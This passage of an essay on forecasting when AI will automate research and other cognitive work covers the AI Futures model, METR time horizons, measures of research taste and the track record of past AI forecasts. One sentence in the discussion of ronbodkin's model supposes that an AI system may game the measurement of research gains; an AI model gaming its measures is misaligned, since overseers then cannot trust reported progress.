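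The advantage of this method is that critics can see which lags the forecaster has assumed and dispute them one at a time. One critic objected to how the forecaster estimates the time needed to cross each gap. The critic argued that the gaps are abilities nobody can yet measure well, so estimates based on past benchmark progress will be too short. The critic thought Claude 3.7 Sonnet had remarkable programming skills but couldn't do the critic's own job for even an hour, and the critic found it hard to say exactly what was missing.

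Another critic thought the list left out the ability to come up with new approaches to AI. If progress requires them, automating engineering might speed up only the less important research and leave the more important work to people. The method's author replied that making experiments easier to run should also help people find new approaches sooner. That is plausible, but it assumes the missing ability would only slow progress, as damp ground slows a fire, when it could stop progress like a firebreak. The number of months to allow for the delay is also still a guess.

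### From automated coding to everything else

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a more detailed model in December 2025. Its main milestones are:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Can replace all the coding staff of a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Can do all the company's AI research, with judgment as good as the top human researcher's |
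| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Further ahead of the best people than they are of the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Cotra (2026) writes in *Six milestones for AI automation* that, for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, choosing a different definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. She counts AI research as fully automated if a leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed. A much earlier milestone is when research would continue at all without them.

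The AI Futures model forecasts when coding will be automated by extending METR's time-horizon trend to the horizon an automated coder would need. It adjusts the trend for slower growth in computing power and staff, and for AI's help with research. It also accounts for the fact that doublings may get easier as horizons grow.

The next stage depends on what AI researchers call research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Automated coders can carry out experiments faster, but the company still has limited computing power to run them on. After a while, faster coding hardly helps, and progress depends on getting more out of each experiment. The model's forecast therefore depends on how good AI's research taste is when automated coding arrives and how quickly it improves.

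Once AI does all the research in the model, new ideas become harder to find, but AI gets better at finding them. Suppose each step forward requires twice as much research effort as the previous one and makes AI 2.5 times as productive. Each step then takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes 4.8 months and the infinite series adds up to 30 months, although in reality progress would hit some limit before then. If each step makes AI only 1.6 times as productive, the steps take 6 months, 7.5 months, 9.4 months and so on, so progress slows down. A modest difference in how quickly research taste improves can therefore decide whether there is an explosion.

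All of this is about AI research. To cover law or management, the model converts research ability into general ability, a step the December post calls "very rough". The model also assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland thought a shortage of data would probably push the forecast somewhat later. Partly for this reason, and partly to allow for unknown mistakes, he set his own median at mid-2032, rather than the model's late 2030.

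The same post reports that the new model predicted full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model. Most of the difference came from a change in how the group modelled AI's help with research, and less came from new evidence about AI.

### The length and shape of the horizon trend

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved its forecast dates earlier again. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had assumed that METR's time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months and that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years. He shortened the doubling time to four months and the required horizon to one year, making the second change because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

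In a simple extrapolation, changing the doubling time and the required horizon moves the date by about two years. Starting from a horizon of one hour, reaching three working years (about 6,000 hours) takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at 5.5 months each. Reaching one working year takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at four months each. In the full model, these changes and some new data moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's measurements supported the faster doubling time, but no measurement establishes how long a horizon an automated coder needs.

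Forecasters also disagree about whether horizons should grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling easier than the last, even without AI's help. The AI Futures forecasters think this is likely, because people seem to have general skills for handling long projects. Someone who can plan a one-year project, notice when it is going wrong and change course can probably manage a two-year project too. An AI that had learned these skills might need much less progress to go from one-year projects to two-year projects than it needed to go from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks.

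Suppose the horizon is one hour and the next doubling takes four months. The table compares steady doublings with doublings that each take 10% less time than the one before.

| Horizon needed | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | 30 months | 22 months |
| One working year | 44 months | 27 months |
| 100 working years | 70 months | 34 months |
| No limit | Never | 40 months |

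If an automated coder needs a time horizon of 100 years rather than one month, its forecast arrival is 40 months later when the horizon doubles at a steady rate, but only 12 months later when each doubling is 10% quicker than the last. Forecasters who expect faster-than-exponential growth therefore don't need to know the required horizon nearly as precisely.

Jacob Hilton has argued that it is unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a faster-than-exponential curve fitted to METR's 50% horizons. He also doubted that general skills let people do projects of any length. In his account of the horizon, a task is as hard as its hardest subtask, which suggests one reason for doubt. Good planning wouldn't help an AI with a subtask it can't do, so each doubling of the horizon would be as hard as the last.

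The data hardly distinguish the two curves. An AI Futures forecaster mostly agreed with Hilton about this, but still found it very counterintuitive that long projects would not get easier to extend. METR's doubling time has shortened since 2024, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because AI's help with research or heavier spending on training could also have shortened it.

Another argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that if AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, its horizon should become infinite at some finite date, which can't happen with steady doublings. But METR's horizon depends on how often AI succeeds, not on whether it outperforms people. An AI that completed 40% of ten-year projects, when people completed only 20%, would outperform people and still have a 50% horizon of less than ten years.

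In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call both the required horizon and the shape of the trend huge weaknesses of their method. They add two other ways to forecast automated coding, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up the companies' own software engineers. They prefer the second, and extrapolate the speed-up minus one, so that no help from AI counts as zero. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, this quantity is 0.5. After two doublings it is 2, which means engineers are three times as fast.

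This replaces a test score with an effect on real work, but the real work is still programming.

### The forecasts of November 2026

In November the group moved its dates forward again, mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power of 0.8). METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, for which the same calculation gives an AI contribution of between 1.2 and 2.4 times.

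Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 takes more than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power. In August, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive.

All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or outperform top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks before 2028. Their post compares several methods.

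| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that AI companies' staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up in research per point on Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
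| A simple model by Davidson | 2027 |
| The AI Futures model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method runs the model with many combinations of assumptions and discards the runs that don't match METR's estimate. This is reasonable if only the model's numbers were wrong and its structure is sound. But an outcome with a probability of less than 4% may mean that the model leaves something out. In that case, the remaining runs may match the present for the wrong reasons and soon become inaccurate. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to both the numbers and the model's structure, but could not draw strong conclusions about what had gone wrong. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later.

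The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than agreement between six independent forecasts would be. The extrapolation of research taste is a simplified version of the AI Futures model, and all the methods rely on much the same evidence about AI research. None of them uses data on how quickly AI is improving at law or management.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely endorses METR's findings, but his main objection is that they concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect slower progress usually accept that AI could become superhuman at AI research, but doubt that it would then quickly master everything else, because developers might still have to collect data in other fields. METR's study provides no evidence about that step. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration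 at Anthropic, so AI's own contribution may be smaller than it seems.

Narayanan doubts even that automating tasks leads to faster research. He expects people to give AI the work they understand well enough to specify as tasks, and to keep the work in between, which is hard to describe but still necessary. AI could then do 100% of the specified tasks at Anthropic without any sudden change in the pace of research. In Anthropic's data, the highest level of automation was still at 0%.

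Another way to interpret the 1.7 is to compare it with the guess in Davidson's model that AI would be making AI research between 1.3 and 1.8 times as fast by the time it could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. If that guess was right, AI may not yet be able to readily automate most of the economy's cognitive tasks, and the further three years or less to which he gave even odds would start about now. But AI may have sped up AI research more, relative to other work, than he expected, in which case automation elsewhere would be below 20% despite the fast pace of research.

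### One slow skill

Research taste matters so much in these models that researchers have begun to measure it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used eight AI research problems, each with a score to improve. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same in every test, wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per problem. The best human attempt at each problem was the standard.

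If a model needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours of computing, its compute multiplier is 2. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. For the leading models, the multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025 and every 14 months before then.

Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the final scores, regardless of how much computing the models had used. On that measure, the leading models' results relative to the expert's doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Taste therefore grew 16-fold a year or less than twofold, depending on the scale. The compute multiplier fits the AI Futures model better, because that model treats taste as a way to get more out of limited computing power. But when scores rise slowly near the end of a run, a slightly better choice of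 experiments can save many hours, so a fast-growing multiplier may reflect only small improvements in the results.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month doubling time into the AI Futures model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The probability that better taste alone would cause ever faster progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive. They had deliberately chosen problems that are easy to check and give quick feedback.

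Much of a researcher's judgment is about questions whose answers have no numerical score. On the safety research proposals that Baig and colleagues used, the best model was still much worse than human researchers at predicting which proposal experts would prefer. Research taste may therefore consist of several skills, some improving quickly and others slowly.

The forum user ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variation of the AI Futures model to explore this possibility. In it, an AI company makes progress in three steps:

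1. Researchers or AI systems run small experiments, and their judgment determines how good the experiments are.
2. The company tries the best result at full scale, where only part of the measured gain survives.
3. Part of the remaining gain has real value, such as making the AI more useful, and the rest improves only the measurement.

AI can learn to predict what will still work at full scale, because the company can run the experiment and compare the result with the prediction. ronbodkin calls the third step validity and expects AI to learn to judge it more slowly. Real value is hard to measure, a system may find ways to game the measurement, and some gains can only be tested by using the AI in the world.

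The model measures skill in standard deviations of ability among human researchers. In the AI Futures model, research taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. When ronbodkin applies that rate to both kinds of judgment, the forecast is that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in June 2027, close to the AI Futures median of July. If judgment of validity alone improves more slowly, by 0.5 standard deviations per year of progress at that pace, the date moves back 20 months to February 2029.

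Judgment of validity improves six times as slowly, but the wait from November 2026 grows only about fourfold, from about 7 months to about 27. The model measures improvement per year of progress at the 2025 pace, so faster progress in the rest of the research also speeds up this skill. If AI speeds up research threefold, judgment of validity improves by 1.5 standard deviations in a calendar year instead of 0.5.

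Whether that would happen depends on why the skill is slow to improve. Faster research should help if AI lacks good judgment because researchers haven't found the right training method, but it may help very little if AI has to wait to see how customers use a product. Suppose the skill has to improve by 3 standard deviations. If it improves by 0.5 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, it needs six years of such progress, which would take two calendar years if research runs three times as fast. If it improves by 0.5 standard deviations per calendar year regardless of research speed, it takes six calendar years, and the milestone moves into the 2030s.

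The scale for research taste is also uncertain. The AI Futures model treats the value of taste as roughly exponential in standard deviations. If a researcher 3 standard deviations above the median gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment, one who is 9 standard deviations above would get about 50 times as much (3.7³). No person is that far above the median, so the only way to check is to build an AI with that much taste. The model caps taste, and a survey of 12 people gives some support to the scale within the human range.

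ronbodkin's figure of 0.5 is an assumption as well. To estimate it, a company could record which measured gains its models judged to be valuable and check months later whether users had benefited. It would have to repeat this with several generations of models to get a rate, and by then the June 2027 date might already have passed.

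## The record of past forecasts

Nobody can yet check a forecast of when AI will do all cognitive tasks, but many shorter-term forecasts have reached their target dates. Most of them concern benchmark scores. A few concern work that people expected to be hard for AI, and those are better evidence of how far AI might lag on unmeasured tasks.

### Early forecasts of benchmark scores

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group offered prizes for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. At the time, the best AI solved 6.9% of the competition mathematics problems in MATH. Professional forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the score reached 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). They also expected 57% on MMLU, where the result was 68%. Progress fell short of the forecast on only one benchmark, which tested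 whether image-recognition systems could cope with pictures altered to fool them. Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, and the MATH and MMLU results both fell well inside the ranges he had given, according to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the same people expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so their underestimate of AI was not just general pessimism about technology.

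Forecasters who already expected fast progress did better. In late 2024, 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. The forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual), and too high for SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 81% actual). They were too low for cybersecurity contests (62% forecast, 82% actual) and for simple computer-use tasks (60% forecast, 73% actual), although computer use was supposed to be one of AI's weaknesses.

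The forecasters did worse on questions about the wider world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compares forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and himself with what happened over the following 18 months. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

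| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (difficult programming problems) | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours at the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
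| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster was even further off. The 2054 date is the median from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers.

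Most of these six mistakes probably share one cause, so they are not independent. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Over 18 months, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 6-fold, while one that doubles every four months grows about 23-fold. Someone who expected 12-fold growth would have been too low by about half, and probably too low on other benchmarks too.

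Todd also misjudged what low scores meant. On the S-shaped curve that capability indexes use, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. If the odds of a correct answer double every few months, a score of 2% rises to about 4%, then 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57%. The first step adds two points and the sixth adds 17, so a forecaster who expects two more points each time will predict scores that are far too low.

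Company leaders, by contrast, were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. They know what unreleased models can do, which should make their forecasts better than most, but they also have an incentive to impress investors. They were probably also too optimistic because they often forecast how companies would use AI, which takes longer than getting a model to pass a test. For example, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts both as misses. By mid-2026, however, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing 80% of the company's code, according to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026).

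Todd's rule comes from short-range predictions. It doesn't follow that something a company leader expects in five years will take between five and 15.

Most forecasters, including Todd, were right to expect slow change in one area: they predicted that AI would have no large effects on economic output or employment by now. This fits the view that AI lags at much of the work in the economy, but it could also be because companies are slow to adopt AI for work it already does well.

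### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The longest time horizon METR had reported by then was 4 hours 49 minutes. Two more doublings would have brought it to a little under 20 hours by December. She raised this to a median of 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

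By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative. METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was already about 12 hours, but its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours contained her whole range, so the estimate alone was weak evidence against her forecast. She gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. Cotra, who had joined METR by then, now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

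Faisal reports a horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week, from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. This is at the top of her January range but less than half of her March guess, so she may have overcorrected. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks and the year was not over.

Her other numbers for 2026 look too low. She predicted a score of 169 on Epoch AI's capability index, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. She predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $110 billion in December, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. A year earlier, she had erred in both directions, overestimating most benchmark scores and badly underestimating revenue, even though she came third of the 421 forecasters in the 2025 survey.

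Cotra also made ten forecasts about specific tasks. She gave about an 80% chance that AI would be able to do each of five tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. In August she reviewed them in a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Kind of task | 80% chance by the end of 2026 | Status in August | 20% chance by the end of 2026 | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
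| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at the new game Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a four-minute film with a fairly coherent plot | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
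| Game design | Make a two-hour story game as good as the worst ones on sale | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text game as good as an admired one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper good enough for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year. With over four months left, it had probably managed three of the easier ones and arguably one of the harder ones. Cotra thought the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was clearly ahead, while video and logistics were roughly on schedule. It was unclear whether AI could write the journal paper, because it had settled more than a dozen open questions but people doubted that it could explain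 the work well enough.

The wedding is the clearest example of a task on which AI lagged, but nobody had tested it. Cotra reasoned that she would have heard if AI had planned a wedding from start to finish, because many people would pay for an AI wedding planner. She expected AI's poor reliability and judgment to cause serious problems in a project that size. Her reasoning is weaker for the birthday party. AI seemed to have every skill needed to plan one, and a parent might have used it without telling anyone. An AI-planned party might also be possible but cost more to set up than a parent would want to spend. Cotra asked two AI models whether such a party had happened. One answered probably yes and the other probably no, and she leaned towards the second answer.

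### ARC-AGI and the tasks that stopped lagging

The ARC-AGI tests, which include the visual puzzles described earlier, seemed for a time to show a lasting weakness of AI. In April 2025 a sceptical forum post, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, cited scores close to zero on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's models scored 3% on that test in May 2025 and 95.8% in November 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, places a system in a simple game without telling it the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November the best models scored between 70% and 79% on the standard setup, according to two posts by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

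| ARC-AGI-3 | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March 2026 | Under 1% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | |

AI may have gained an ability it had lacked, like a fire crossing a firebreak. Or developers may have put extra work into the tests because the tests were famous and a high score was good publicity, which is like adding fuel at one spot.

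Part of the rise came from changes in test settings rather than better models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-5.6. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning as it played, and the other condensed old material. With both on, GPT-5.6 solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup. The model had not changed, so some of its apparent inability came from the way the test handled its memory.

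The setup still matters for stronger models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own setup, according to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). Better models helped too, since GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by nearly eight points on the standard setup.

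*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 prize competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. The winning systems can run without an internet connection, so they did not use the large commercial models. If a system built specifically for these puzzles can score 91%, a high score is not good evidence of a general ability to handle new problems. A commercial model may have achieved its score in a more general way, but outsiders don't know how much its developers trained it on similar puzzles.

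Models' near-zero scores at the start of ARC-AGI-3 are also evidence against a broad firebreak crossing. If progress on the earlier puzzles had come from a general skill at working out unfamiliar rules, we would expect models to have done reasonably well at the new games from the beginning. The memory problem makes this evidence less certain, because models may have had the skill but been unable to use it. A clearer test would be a fourth version in a format developers had never seen, with memory switched on from the first day. A starting score of 60% would suggest a general ability, while another score near zero would suggest that developers have to deal with each format separately.

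The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If AI crossed a firebreak, it should soon improve at other work that depends on exploring and learning unfamiliar rules, without much special effort. If developers targeted the puzzles, progress should be fast only where they choose to work and can score the results.

On either explanation, the near-zero scores were a poor guide to how long the lag would last. Research mathematics was a similar case. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. Even Jacob Hilton, who had predicted that AI would progress much faster in mathematics than in office work, thought he had underestimated how fast mathematics would move. But puzzles and proofs are both easy to check, so success at them is much weaker evidence about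 tasks that are harder to check, such as planning a wedding.

### Fast forecasts that failed

Self-driving cars are a well-known case of AI progress taking much longer than its promoters expected. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla's first robotaxi service began in June 2025, with a small number of cars in Austin and an employee in each. Waymo had opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, so the technology worked in one place years before it spread to many others.

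Driving is physical work, not a cognitive task as defined here, but the reason for the delay applies to cognitive tasks too. A car that completes 99% of its trips without help is impressive in a demonstration but too unreliable to be a taxi. To get from 99% to 99.99%, its developers have to halve the failure rate 6.6 times. If each halving takes eight months, that is more than four years of work, during which the success rate rises by less than one percentage point. An AI that does payroll or answers customers' legal questions may need a similarly long period of improvement. Rare cases, such as the traffic cones and wet concrete described earlier, lengthen that period.

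Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, made a similar mistake about medicine. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, whose work includes much more than spotting abnormalities in scans.

AI Forecast Ledger lists 11 prominent forecasts, five of which it had settled by September 2026. The only one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics Olympiad. The misses were Hinton's forecast, the two by Amodei and Altman, and Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The successful forecast was about a contest with a scoring rule, while the others were about jobs or general ability. Five forecasts are too few to establish a pattern, especially since the site favors bold forecasts by picking those that attracted the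 most attention.

In another failed forecast, people in the AI industry hoped that practice on mathematics and programming would also make models better at work that is hard to check. During 2025, it became clear that this was mostly not happening, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. The hope had been reasonable, because earlier training in following instructions had carried over to almost everything people asked of the models.

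The disappointment then made some people too pessimistic. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected that making them work would take another decade. Other critics said that agents would need continual learning or a different design before they could do significant jobs. Wiblin reports that two months later programmers, including Karpathy, found that agents could carry out substantial projects alone, although Wiblin knew of no progress on any of the supposed obstacles. This counts against the idea that the need for continual learning is a firebreak for all long tasks. It is weaker evidence about work outside programming, and Wiblin notes that AI was still struggling to run a real café and a real shop in 2026.

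Scoring forecasts on a fixed date can also hide the difference between those that come true late and those that never do. The State of AI Report, an annual review by an investor, lists 57 of its past predictions, of which 30 came true on time, eight partly did and 19 failed. Its editors attribute the failures mostly to timing. For example, they predicted in 2018 that access to Asian chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China, marked the prediction as a failure in 2019, and saw it come true by 2022. For a task where AI lags, a forecast that is three years early at first counts as a failure, as does a forecast of something current methods can never do.

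### Which forecasts get a score

The record is much more informative about measured tasks than about the rest, because forecasters can only score questions with clear outcomes. People rarely enter questions like "Will AI become good at managing people?" in forecasting contests because, unlike "Will AI reach 80% on FrontierMath by December?", they have no clear outcome. Past forecasts are therefore a skewed sample of possible forecasts, much as benchmarks are a skewed sample of cognitive tasks. Planned Obsolescence acknowledges this skew even in the ten varied tasks above. Cotra chose them partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

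We also can't tell from people's benchmark forecasts whose broader predictions are right. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who expects AI to automate most work fairly soon, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that it will take decades. Two such people could expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores mean for other work, so another year of correct benchmark forecasts would not settle their disagreement.

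In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the first 38 questions to resolve, which covered energy and weapons as well as AI, and how likely they thought various long-term catastrophes were. Individual superforecasters and experts did no better on those questions than a simple rule that extended the current trend. That is a good reason to start from the trend when there is one, but nobody has a trend for tasks like planning a wedding.

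Forecasters could write better questions about work where AI lags if they were willing to pay for the answers. For example, they could predict whether, by the end of 2028, an AI will plan 20 weddings so well that the couples rate it at least as highly as a human planner. Organisers would have to find the couples and compensate them if things went wrong. They would also need to repeat the trial each year and record which parts went badly, to see how quickly AI was improving.
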